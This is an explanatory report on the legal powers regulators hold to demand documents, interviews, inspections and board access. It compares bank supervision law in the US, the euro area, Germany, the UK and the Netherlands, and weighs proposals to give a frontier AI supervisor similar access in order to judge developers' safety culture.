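# Statutory powers to compel information, documents and interviews from frontier AI developers

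## What a power to compel is, and what judging a safety culture requires

A power to compel is a legal right to demand information, documents or interviews, with a penalty for anyone who refuses or answers falsely. Regulators hold such powers over banks, nuclear power stations, aircraft makers and many other businesses. The reach of these powers varies a good deal. One regulator may be able to demand only documents, while another can question employees or attend board meetings.

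Governments have begun to write powers of this kind into laws on artificial intelligence, mainly for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do a wide range of tasks, and it separately regulates AI systems, the products and services that use a model. The Act places its strictest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives requests for information, access to models and recalls of models as examples of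 its enforcement powers.

Bank supervisors go further. They can demand records, question staff and, in some countries, sit in on board meetings, and they use that access to judge how a bank handles risk, whether or not it has broken a rule. Whether AI developers warrant the same treatment is disputed. The dispute is about which powers an assessment of safety culture needs that current AI law lacks. Safety culture means, roughly, the shared habits and beliefs that decide how people in an organisation treat safety when it conflicts with other aims. For example, after an AI developer releases a new model on the planned date, an official might want to know whether the staff who tested it felt able to delay the launch.

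### Five kinds of access

An official can ask a company for access, and the company may agree. Compelling the company requires a statute that sets out who must comply, on what grounds an official can use the power, and what happens to anyone who refuses or lies. Statutes differ on these points, but each kind of access has a usual pattern.

The duty to hand over records normally binds the company and covers existing records, such as emails, test results and minutes. A supervisor may be able to demand these at any time, whereas an investigator commonly has to state a purpose or a suspected breach and describe the documents. A company that refuses is typically fined, sometimes by an amount that grows daily, and a person who destroys or forges records may commit a crime. In the launch case, the official would ask for the test results, the messages about the release date and the minutes of the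 meeting that approved it. The official will probably find the message if an engineer wrote that the team needed two more weeks, but there will be no record to hand over if she only said so in a corridor or kept the thought to herself.

Written questions can make a company produce new information. The formal instrument is a request for information, a written demand for documents or answers with a deadline. The duty to respond again falls on the company, and the penalty usually covers incomplete or misleading answers as well as silence. Falsehood is a bigger worry here than with old emails, because someone writes the answers for the regulator to read. If a regulator asks who could have stopped the release and whether anyone tried, the company will tend to have its lawyers draft the reply, so the official receives the company's account of what its staff felt.

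An inspection is a visit by officials to a firm's premises to examine records and ask questions. The company must let them in, and the people inside must not obstruct them. Because entry is intrusive, statutes often require a formal decision or a court warrant first, or set other conditions, and back the power with fines for obstruction or help from the police. Officials can choose what to examine instead of relying on what the company selects. They might find, for example, a release checklist that was completed before the last test had finished. Their right to ask questions during the visit can be narrow, though, and a duty to explain a document does not necessarily require staff to say how they felt about a decision.

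A compelled interview requires a named person to attend and answer questions. The duty begins with a summons or formal notice, and the person can be fined, held in contempt of court or prosecuted for a false statement. A law may punish lies told in an interview even if attendance was voluntary, so a clause that lets a regulator "interview staff" leaves open whether staff may decline. A voluntary interview is a much weaker tool. For the launch question, a compelled interview is the most direct route, because the official can ask the tester whether she felt able to speak up and can follow up a hesitant answer, though she may still not be candid.

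Board observation, in which a supervisor attends meetings of a firm's board or its committees, works differently from the other powers. The company must tell the observer about the meeting and admit her, as part of continuing oversight and rarely because of any suspicion. The observer does not ask for answers, so the company has none to falsify. The company breaches its duty if it shuts her out, but it can make observation less useful without a breach by settling the matter before the meeting. Observation cannot show her how the board approved a past launch, but at the meeting on the next launch she can see whether the head of safety gets five minutes or an hour, and how the chair handles an objection.

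### Supervision and investigation

A regulator can demand a firm's meeting minutes as part of either supervision or an investigation. Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm, with access that does not depend on suspecting a breach. An investigation is a bounded inquiry into a suspected breach. Supervision has a long history in American law. *Regulatory Monitors*, a 2019 law review article by Rory Van Loo, traces how the largest federal regulators have accumulated, since the Civil War, authority to collect documents and enter private spaces "without any suspicion of wrongdoing".

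*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which Wills wrote for the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision as a system in which officials can gather non-public information outside the normal investigatory process and have discretion over how to act on it, from informal advice to delaying a product. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which builds on his work, adds that supervisors generally assess a firm's process for managing risk before they look at the risk itself. It gives an example of the kind of question bank supervisors ask in routine meetings: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

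That is very nearly the launch question, and it shows why the distinction between an investigator and a supervisor matters. Releasing a model despite a tester's private doubts may well break no rule. In that case an investigator has no grounds to open a case, but a supervisor can still ask about the decision. An investigator may be able to step in after an accident, but by then everyone at the company knows that the decision went wrong and that their answers could count against them. The AI Act also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending a formal request.

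Wills warns that open-ended access could lead to arbitrary decisions and deference to the industry, and could make a supervisor holding company secrets a target for hackers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would therefore allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work. He thinks frontier AI meets that test.

### The company and the employee

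A power over a company and a power over an individual employee can have similar statutory wording ("the regulator may require information") but produce very different evidence. If the duty falls on the company, it chooses who speaks for it and pays any fine. An employer cannot answer for an employee who is bound personally. She bears the legal risk herself, but she can truthfully tell her manager that she had no choice.

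If the official asks the company the launch question, the chief executive may honestly answer that anyone could have called a halt, and still be wrong about the people lower down. In a report published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, an expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety processes found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. People the panel interviewed doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

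### Safety culture and risk culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. According to the IAEA (1998), the UN's nuclear agency, an international advisory group introduced it in 1986 in its review of the Chernobyl accident, and in 1991 set out a basis for judging whether an organisation's safety culture is effective. The definition used by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, is the most useful here because it addresses conflicts between safety and other goals. The *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines safety culture as the values and behaviours that result from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It names nine traits, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. It says such traits matter most when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost,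 which for an AI developer would include a launch date.

Banks call their equivalent of safety culture "risk culture". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, defines it as an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours related to risk awareness, risk taking and risk management. The FSB (2014) says that people in a sound risk culture recognise, assess, escalate and address risks greater than the institution has decided to accept. The FSB declines to prescribe a "target" culture.

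These definitions differ slightly. The nuclear one ranks safety above competing goals. Taking risks is part of a bank's business, so the financial one is about whether the bank takes them deliberately and whether bad news reaches senior staff. Under the nuclear standard, a developer that launches despite a serious safety objection has to justify doing so, whatever procedure it followed. Under the banking standard, the launch might be fine if the objection reached people with the authority to decide and they weighed it properly. European AI rules are closer to the banking standard. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act, calls for signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and a "reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". Its indicators include room to challenge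 decisions, anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take their concerns to the authorities. These are examples joined by "and/or", so no single one is decisive.

The official also needs to know whether a safety objection would stop a release, not only whether staff feel able to raise one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of industrial disasters to AI and returns to the space shuttle Challenger. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from controlling the decision. The paper concludes that permission to dissent is necessary but insufficient, and that what matters is whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. The official can check part of this in a developer's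 release procedure, which either gives the safety team a veto or doesn't. But the paper also warns against treating culture as something a company can install, like an operating system, and the procedure wouldn't show whether anyone dares to use the veto.

Culture is hard to see from outside mainly because what people do under pressure can differ from written policy. Schein (2014), in a paper drafted for an IAEA meeting, describes doctors who were not washing their hands often enough, even after persuasion and rules had been tried. The reasons, which were inconvenience and lost time, came out only when someone gathered groups of doctors and sincerely asked them. According to the IAEA, even watching people at work shows only the surface of a culture, and an assessor has to interpret what people do and say to identify the assumptions they share. Outsiders who judge AI developers often have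 less evidence than that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for a strong risk culture because its framework, the document setting out how it manages severe risks, mentions "embedding risk-aware practices" in daily work. The score may be right, but it measures the framework's wording. The framework also credits interviews with the company's own engineers for revealing early warning signs, but a reader of the document has no access to those interviews.

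### The rival answers

In a discussion of bank supervision published by Starling Insights, one contributor argues that supervisors "must have a clear mandate to go beyond policies and codes" and look at actual practice. People disagree about how much an official can learn about actual practice at AI developers without compelling anyone to speak, and about who should examine it.

Wills would give the regulator a bank supervisor's full powers to obtain documents, interview employees at all levels and observe internal meetings, with no need to suspect a breach. A narrower view holds that documents and access to the model are enough, which is broadly the approach of the EU's original rules for model providers. A middle option adds inspections and questioning, but not a supervisor's standing presence. The laws to examine for this option are the EU's 2026 amendments and those of South Korea and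 China. Others would rely on public disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, so the regulator would depend on the tester who wanted to delay the launch coming forward.

Independent auditors with access agreed by contract are another candidate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they judge whether a company's culture actively looks for hidden weaknesses, as well as checking that safety policies exist. The last answer is that the powers already exist in law. In *The Missing Regulatory State*, Van Loo (2019) argues that American regulators, above all the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, have "untapped power" to monitor emerging risks in big technology companies.

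## What bank supervisors can demand by law

Wills's proposal to give an AI regulator the powers of a bank supervisor could mean several things, because those powers differ from country to country. An American examiner can question a bank's officers under oath. A German supervisor can attend and speak at meetings of a bank's supervisory board, whereas the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has no express right to attend. In the United Kingdom, a supervisor must appoint an investigator before it can force an employee to attend an interview.

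A banking version of the launch case makes the statutes easier to compare. A bank launches a new kind of loan on schedule, although a junior analyst in its risk department privately thought it should wait. The supervisor wants the bank's papers on the launch, the analyst's account and a chance to watch the board discuss the next product.

### United States

Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises those with a national charter, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share most of the others with state authorities. The OCC's main power dates from the National Bank Act of 1864 and is now in section 481 of title 12 of the US Code. It requires examiners to examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and allows them to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs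 of the bank". The section does not list the records a bank must open, but "all the affairs" is broad enough to cover the emails, risk assessments and minutes behind a new loan.

The same section lets the examiner question "any of the officers and agents" of the bank under oath. A junior analyst is not an officer and might not count as an agent. Congress used broader wording for companies affiliated with a national bank, listing officers, directors, employees and agents in the version published by the Federal Reserve. The narrower wording probably makes little difference in practice, because section 1820(c) allows the federal banking agencies to take sworn testimony in connection with an examination. As printed in the U.S. Code (2021), section 1820(c) covers "any matter in respect to the affairs or ownership" of the bank and does not restrict who can testify.

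If the analyst refuses to come, the agency can use the powers in section 1818(n), which section 1820(c) incorporates. It can subpoena documents or her testimony, and if she ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order her to comply. If she wilfully refuses, she is personally liable for a misdemeanour, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

Examiners do not need a warrant to examine a bank. Section 1820(d) requires a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The OCC can examine a bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. It has long used this power to keep resident examiners at the largest banks, where each works at one bank all year, although no section creates that post by name.

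Stationing an examiner at a bank changes how she asks questions more than what she can legally demand. An examiner who meets the head of risk every week can ask about a loan in passing, without a notice or a subpoena, and see whether the answer has changed since last month. Congress has also recognised the danger of such closeness, and section 1820(k) bars a senior examiner with continuing responsibility for a bank from taking a job there for a year after leaving the agency.

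None of these sections expressly entitles an examiner to attend a board meeting. A meeting in progress is arguably among "all the affairs of the bank", but the OCC can get much of the same information more easily from the minutes and the sworn testimony of people who were there. Examiners routinely meet boards to present their findings, but the directors there are responding to the examiner, so she learns less about how they argue with one another.

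American law most severely punishes people who obstruct an examination or lie in one. *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023), section 1517 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, sets a maximum of five years in prison for anyone who "corruptly obstructs or attempts to obstruct" an examination. "Corruptly" limits the offence to people with an improper purpose, so forgetting about an email is unlikely to qualify. The general offence of lying to the federal government normally carries the same maximum. A bank that simply withholds records faces civil penalties under section 1818(i), which grow with each day of the violation.

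### The euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 under Regulation 1024/2013, which is reproduced in its *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026). Article 10 lets the ECB demand all the information it needs for its supervisory tasks from banks, their holding companies, people belonging to those companies, and outside firms to which they have outsourced work. If a bank hired a software company to score loan applicants, for example, the ECB could demand information directly from that company. The ECB can also require information at regular intervals and in a fixed format, such as a quarterly return. Professional secrecy rules do not exempt anyone from providing the information.

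Article 11 also lets the ECB conduct "general investigations", which, despite the name, do not require it to suspect a breach. The ECB must adopt a formal decision, and the investigation must be necessary for its supervisory tasks. The ECB can then require documents, examine and copy books and records, and obtain "written or oral explanations" from the bank or its staff.

The analyst is on the staff, so the ECB has a right to her explanation, though the regulation does not provide for an oath. Nothing in Article 11 limits "explanations" to those of documents or transactions, but the word fits them better than it fits an answer about whether she felt able to object.

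People outside the bank's staff are mostly free to decline an interview. Article 11 lets the ECB interview "any other person who consents to be interviewed". On a plain reading, this includes an analyst who has since resigned, perhaps because of the loan. The ECB would need her consent, even though she may well be franker about the loan than her former colleagues because she no longer depends on the bank for a salary.

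The ECB can also inspect a bank's premises under Article 12. It must adopt a decision and notify the national supervisor, but it can arrive without warning the bank if a warning would make the inspection less effective. Inspectors have all the powers in Article 11. If someone resists, the national authority must help the inspectors, if necessary by sealing rooms and records. Some countries require a court to authorise an inspection or the use of force. Under Article 13, the judge can check that the ECB's decision is authentic and that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

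None of these articles mentions attending board meetings. The ECB can act on what it has learned without finding an infringement. Under Article 16 it can order improvements when a bank's arrangements and processes "do not ensure a sound management and coverage of its risks". If several analysts had kept quiet about their doubts, that could be evidence of such a failure even though the loan was legal.

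A bank that defies an ECB decision risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, or twice what it gained or saved by the breach. The ECB can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A separate regulation on ECB sanctions, Regulation 2532/98, sets those ceilings. To penalise individuals, the ECB generally asks national authorities to open proceedings under their own law, so an employee's legal risk depends partly on where her bank is.

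### Germany

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, supervises smaller banks together with the central bank, the Bundesbank, and helps the ECB supervise larger ones. Section 44 of the Banking Act (Kreditwesengesetz) contains most of BaFin's powers of access. At BaFin's request, a bank, the members of its governing bodies and its employees must provide information on all business matters and hand over documents. Because employees owe this duty themselves, BaFin can question an analyst directly about a loan.

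BaFin can inspect a bank with or without a reason. Its staff may enter the bank's business premises during normal working hours, and the bank must tolerate the inspection. BaFin can also send the Bundesbank or a firm of auditors in its place and recover the cost from the bank.

Section 44(4) allows BaFin to send representatives to meetings of a bank's shareholders and supervisory bodies, where they may speak. The ECB's regulation has no equivalent. Under section 44(5), BaFin can also make the bank call a meeting and put particular items on the agenda. An official who learned of the analyst's doubts could therefore have the new loan brought before the supervisory board, attend the discussion and ask why nobody had raised those doubts.

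This right has a significant limit, however. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business and would normally approve a new product, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Section 44(4) covers the supervisory board. The official would see the managers account for the launch afterwards, but she might miss the meeting in which they decided on it.

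Under section 56 of the same Act, a person who gives BaFin false, incomplete or late information, or refuses to allow an inspection, commits an administrative offence and can be fined. BaFin can also threaten a bank with a coercive payment to make it comply, which is often more useful than punishing it later.

### United Kingdom

Two regulators supervise British banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees their soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers and behave in markets. Section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows either regulator to demand specified information or documents from a licensed firm by written notice. The regulator must reasonably need the material for its functions, but it does not have to suspect wrongdoing. It can send a similar notice to people connected with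 the firm, including employees.

The PRA can use section 165 to require written answers, but not to compel anyone to attend an interview. It could require the analyst to set out what she knew about the loan. If she wrote that she had "some initial reservations", it could send another notice asking what they were.

#### Skilled-person reports

British regulators can also make a bank pay for an outside expert to examine it. Under section 166, the PRA or FCA may require a report by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm, on any matter about which it could demand information under section 165. The regulator defines the subject of the report, then either tells the bank to hire an expert it has nominated or approved, or appoints the expert itself and recovers the cost from the bank.

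The bank and anyone who has provided services to it on the matter must give the expert the help she reasonably requires. If they refuse, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction. The expert can spend weeks interviewing staff and reading files, which a small supervisory team may not have time to do. The regulator doesn't need to suspect a breach to use section 166. It could use the power to find out how a bank's risk department handles objections to new products, and the bank's managers would have no right to stop it on the ground that they had already commissioned their own review.

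A consulting firm hired by a bank may hesitate to write a damning report about it if the firm hopes for more work from banks. The regulator reduces this problem by controlling the choice of expert and the terms of the work, and reduces it further by appointing the expert directly, though the expert may still want the bank as a client later.

#### Interviews after the appointment of an investigator

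A regulator can compel an interview only as part of an investigation. Under section 167, it can appoint investigators to examine a firm's business, ownership or control if there is "good reason" for doing so, which is a lower threshold than suspicion of misconduct. Section 168 applies when circumstances suggest that someone may have committed one of the offences or breaches it lists.

Sections 170 to 175 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* set out investigators' powers. In a section 167 investigation, they can require the firm and anyone connected with it to attend at a stated time and place and answer questions. Connected people include current and former employees, so the analyst could still be questioned after resigning, which might not be true with the ECB. The investigator must reasonably consider the question relevant to the investigation. Investigators can also demand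 documents from any person, and can require current or former employees to explain a document that the firm has produced.

Investigators can compel answers from a wider range of people in more serious matters. In most investigations of suspected misconduct, they can question someone with no connection to the firm if this is "necessary or expedient". For a further group of offences, including insider dealing, they can question anyone who may have relevant information and require all the assistance that person can reasonably give.

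The regulators' own rules require firms to allow access to business premises during reasonable hours, with or without notice. Under section 176, a justice of the peace can issue a warrant for entry by force if, for example, a firm has failed to produce documents that are on the premises. A regulator can also obtain a warrant without first asking for the documents if it has reasonable grounds to believe the firm would destroy them. The warrant authorises a police constable to search, take documents and require people on the premises to explain them. Officials from the regulator can go along and use those powers under the constable's supervision.

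Section 177 sets the penalties. A court can treat a person who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse as if they were in contempt. Someone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information, or destroys documents they know are relevant to an investigation, can go to prison for up to two years. The Act does not expressly allow supervisors to attend board meetings, but they can use its other powers to obtain the board papers and, once they have appointed an investigator, to question every director about what happened.

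### Netherlands

Dutch bank supervisors rely partly on powers that all kinds of inspectors have. Articles 5:15 to 5:20 of the General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht) apply to anyone legally charged with supervising compliance, whether in food hygiene or bank capital. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, designates some of its staff as supervisors for this purpose.

Article 5:15 allows a supervisor to enter any place, with police help if necessary, except a home whose occupant has not consented. Article 5:16 allows her to demand information, and Article 5:17 allows her to inspect and copy business records. If she can't copy them on the spot, she can take them away for a short time in exchange for a receipt. Articles 5:18 and 5:19 cover goods and vehicles and matter much less for a bank.

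The most far-reaching provision is Article 5:20, which obliges everyone to give a supervisor all the cooperation the supervisor can reasonably demand in using their powers, with an exception for people who have a legal duty of professional confidentiality. "Everyone" includes the analyst, even after she has resigned. A supervisor can therefore ask her in person about the launch without appointing an investigator or alleging a breach. The main restraint is Article 5:13, which allows supervisors to use their powers only as far as their task reasonably requires.

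A bank or an employee who refuses can face an administrative fine or a penalty payment under the Financial Supervision Act. Deliberately ignoring a supervisor's lawful demand can also be a criminal offence. Like the ECB's regulation, the articles do not mention board meetings.

### Where board observation has a basis in law

Of these five bodies of law, only Germany's expressly gives a supervisor the right to attend a bank's board meetings, and only those of the supervisory board. Austria gives stronger powers to state commissioners, whom the finance ministry appoints to larger banks. Under section 76 of the Austrian Banking Act, as published by the legal database JUSLINE, a commissioner can speak at any time during meetings of the bodies that the section covers and receives all their minutes. A commissioner who thinks a decision breaks the law must object immediately and inform the Austrian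 financial regulator, and the objection suspends the decision until the regulator rules on it.

Directors have more reason to take a commissioner seriously if she can halt a decision than if she can only observe. But her duty to object concerns legality, and the new loan is legal. If the board dismissed a risk officer's concern in thirty seconds, the commissioner could comment on it but would have no grounds to suspend the decision.

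Supervisors elsewhere also sit in on board meetings, but they ask to attend. ECB supervisors attend some meetings as observers, and De Nederlandsche Bank has done the same when reviewing banks' culture. In Britain, the PRA and FCA sometimes ask to observe a board, and a general duty to cooperate backs the request. The PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 requires a firm to deal with its regulators in an open and cooperative way, and the regulators' conduct rules place a similar duty on many people who work in banks.

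A bank that politely refused might not breach such a rule. It could say that directors speak more freely among themselves and offer full minutes instead. A Dutch supervisor could reply that Article 5:15 lets her enter the boardroom and Article 5:20 obliges the directors to cooperate. That argument has some force, but the right to enter the boardroom does not obviously include a right to listen to the meeting.

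Article 9 of the ECB's regulation also lets it instruct a national authority to use powers that the ECB itself lacks, on the conditions set by national law. In principle, it could tell BaFin to send someone to a German bank's supervisory board meetings under section 44. It could not do this in a country whose law provides no such power, so two banks under ECB supervision may have different obligations to let an official observe their boards.

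Few banks are likely to test any of this, because they need their supervisor's approval for things such as acquisitions and the appointment of senior managers, and the supervisor can respond to a refusal with more inspections and questions. A developer of AI models doesn't need a licence under the EU's AI Act, so an informal request to attend its board meetings would carry less weight, and an AI supervisor would need an express right more than a bank supervisor does.

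### What a supervisor must show first

American examiners, the ECB, BaFin and De Nederlandsche Bank could all require the analyst to give her account of the loan as part of ordinary supervision, even though the loan was legal, because none of them needs to suspect a breach. The ECB would first have to adopt a decision opening an investigation.

British law makes interviews harder to compel. The PRA can demand documents or commission a skilled-person report during normal supervision, but to compel an interview it must appoint an investigator, which requires a "good reason". Under section 170, it must then normally give the firm written notice of the appointment and the reason for it. The bank will call its lawyers, and the analyst will know that she is a witness in a formal investigation. The people involved will probably assume that the PRA suspects wrongdoing, even though the statute may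 not require suspicion. British supervisors therefore rely on voluntary interviews for everyday questions, backed by the duty to cooperate.

Article 13 does not require the ECB to suspect an infringement before inspecting a bank, but suspicion can also matter when an inspection needs a judge's authorisation. The judge cannot demand the ECB's file, but may ask what grounds the ECB has for suspecting an infringement and how serious the infringement is. The ECB would find it hard to explain why it wanted to seal an office at a bank it did not suspect of anything. Its power to inspect without suspicion is therefore most secure when the bank cooperates.

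Even supervisors who don't have to suspect wrongdoing before demanding information face limits on what they can ask. The ECB's demands must be necessary for its tasks, the PRA must reasonably require the information, and the Dutch supervisor must act proportionately. These tests concern how a question relates to the supervisor's job. They are easy to meet in banking because that job includes judging whether a bank manages its risks soundly, and a question about an analyst's unspoken doubts plainly bears on that. The same words would allow much less in a statute that served only to check compliance with a list of duties, because the official would have to connect her question to one of those duties.

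| Power | United States | Euro area (ECB) | Germany | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Yes, through examination or subpoena; no suspicion needed | Yes, including from outsourcing firms; no suspicion needed | Yes; no suspicion needed | Yes, by written notice; no suspicion needed | Yes; no suspicion needed |
| Compelled interviews | Yes, under oath; no suspicion needed | Current staff must explain; people outside the bank's staff mostly by consent | Managers and employees must answer; no suspicion needed | After the appointment of an investigator, for "good reason" or suspected misconduct; covers former staff | Everyone must cooperate within reason; no suspicion needed |
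| Premises | Regular on-site examination; resident examiners at the largest banks | Yes, by ECB decision; court authorisation where national law requires it | Yes, during working hours and without a particular reason | Access under regulators' rules; forced entry needs a warrant | Yes, except homes without consent |
| Board meetings | No express right | No express right; attendance by request, or through national law | Right to attend and speak at supervisory board meetings | No express right; attendance by request, with a general duty to cooperate | No express right; attendance by request |
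| Main penalties | Up to five years in prison for obstruction; daily civil penalties | Fines of up to 10% of turnover, or twice the gain; periodic payments | Administrative fines and coercive payments | Contempt of court; up to two years in prison for false information | Administrative fines and penalty payments; possible prosecution |

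## The case for giving an AI supervisor the same access

An AI statute that copied only the powers in banking law would lack the leverage that bank supervisors get from licences and approvals. Wills would have legislators create that leverage by prohibiting certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. A developer that shut out its supervisor would then put its next model at risk, which probably worries it more than a fine.

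The idea of a supervisory authority for frontier AI goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. It argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model. It therefore called for registration and reporting requirements, and discussed an authority that could request information, investigate sites and revoke licences. Wills adds reasons for giving officials so much freedom in using what they learn.

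### Access and discretion

Wills accepts that the most serious risks of AI are still speculative. Strict rules written today could hold back useful products and still miss the real dangers. Supervision would let the government build expertise and watch for warning signs, then tighten oversight quickly if the evidence justified it.

His supervisor would begin with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. If something in them worried her, she could use her access to documents, meetings and staff to investigate. In the launch case, she could bypass the executives who approved the release and talk directly to the tester who wanted to delay it.

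A supervisor could also choose how to respond. Wills expects supervisors to start gently, for example by passing on one developer's good safety practices to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. A supervisor who heard about the tester's doubts might just ask the company to take another two weeks.

In Wills's account, discretion also encourages candour, because a company that shares information readily can expect lighter oversight. The supervisor's access would extend to unreleased models, so she could learn of a new capability while only the developer knew about it. She could also find out how the developer was using AI in its own work. A law that applies only when a product reaches the market would cover neither.

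In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would use supervision only where the alternatives fail, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that objective. The first condition is the hardest to establish. Disclosure, auditing and formal document requests must all fall short, so Wills's case depends as much on their weaknesses as on the merits of supervision.

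### Why continuous supervision

Others who build on Wills argue that supervision should be continuous, with a team of officials dedicated to each company, partly because companies can game fixed reports. A developer that must report every quarter on whether staff can raise concerns can produce a reassuring answer without changing anything. It will find that harder if an official can ask about a specific recent meeting. There is little evidence on whether AI developers are more inclined to game reports than other companies, but they have a lot of money at stake.

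A dedicated team also learns how a particular company works. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. An official who has followed an AI developer for a year may know, for example, that the company decides on launches in a smaller meeting the day before the formal one.

An AI supervisor would also need access quickly. Developers do much of their safety testing around releases, but they may use their most capable models internally before anyone outside the company knows about them. Such a model could help build its successor, or be stolen, between two annual inspections.

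Supervision on this scale is expensive, and in the United States only nuclear power and the largest banks receive it in full. Advocates think AI warrants it because an accident could be extremely damaging and there are few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If each had a team the size of a Federal Reserve supervisory team, the supervisor would need 75 to 100 people, plus support specialists.

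The analogy with banks and nuclear plants is weaker here because their supervisors have established measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, whereas there is no agreed way to measure the safety of an AI model. Advocates see this as a reason for flexible supervision, since there is no good number to write into a rule. It also means supervisors would often have to rely on their own judgement.

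### Regulating the company instead of the model

Much AI law applies to particular models, but safety culture is a property of the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should focus on the large companies at the frontier. Some of the risks these companies pose have nothing to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check on its executives.

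They also criticise using computing power to decide whom a law covers, which is a problem for Wills's ban. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill of that year. Much of its ability came from reasoning at length before it answered, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't measure. It is also unclear what counts as training. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data or to run an experiment that failed.

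Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Wills could adopt a similar rule, banning such companies from training frontier models without supervision. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and so few firms are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. The harder problem is that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies well below the threshold.

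The regulator would receive information about a developer's work as a whole. The company might have to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and on the tests it had used to look for them. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision that could pose a serious risk, such as a launch, whether the company called it a new model or an update to an old one.

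Ball and Ramakrishnan think some form of transparency requirement is warranted. They also describe stronger options without endorsing them, including a chief risk officer who reports to the board and the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Their argument gives a supervisor good reason to study the company, but they don't say how far she should be able to investigate for herself, including whether she should be able to question the tester or attend a board meeting.

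### The objections to a supervisor with discretion

Wills acknowledges that giving officials discretion is in tension with the rule of law. A company may not know what its supervisor expects, and another supervisor might expect something else. Bank supervision still has this problem. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. In the past, supervisors largely decided how much risk of failure to accept in return for more lending. Detailed capital and liquidity rules now set much of that tradeoff, and Tarullo thinks supervisors should mainly stop banks from undermining it.

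An AI supervisor would be in a position closer to that of the early bank examiners. She would have few detailed rules to rely on, so she would have to judge how much risk the public should bear in return for a more capable model, which is a lot to ask of an unelected official.

One reply is that governments already exercise this kind of discretion over AI, with less structure. An article in Lawfare describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5 by imposing export controls after the model's release. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A statutory supervisor would at least have defined powers and a permanent staff. The article also discusses another arrangement from finance, in which a private industry body writes and enforces the rules under a government agency's supervision.

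Developers could also object that banks get a better deal. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in their history of American bank supervision, describe supervision as a way for banks and the government to share the management of risk. Banks manage the frontline risks, but the government can't avoid responsibility for the risk that remains. The government also insures deposits, which greatly benefits the banks it supervises. AI developers have no equivalent guarantee. But the public would still suffer the consequences of a serious AI accident, so it has an interest in the remaining risk even though it hasn't promised to cover the losses.

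Regular contact can make supervisors too deferential, and AI companies can offer them much higher salaries. Bank and nuclear regulators can guard against this by rotating supervisors among firms, making them wait before taking an industry job, or examining the same issue at several firms at once, which bankers call a horizontal review. A review of how five developers handle objections to a launch could reveal that a supervisor had come to see one company's bad habits as normal. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making authority will attract good staff despite the lower pay, which seems plausible for some people but hard to rely on when hiring a hundred.

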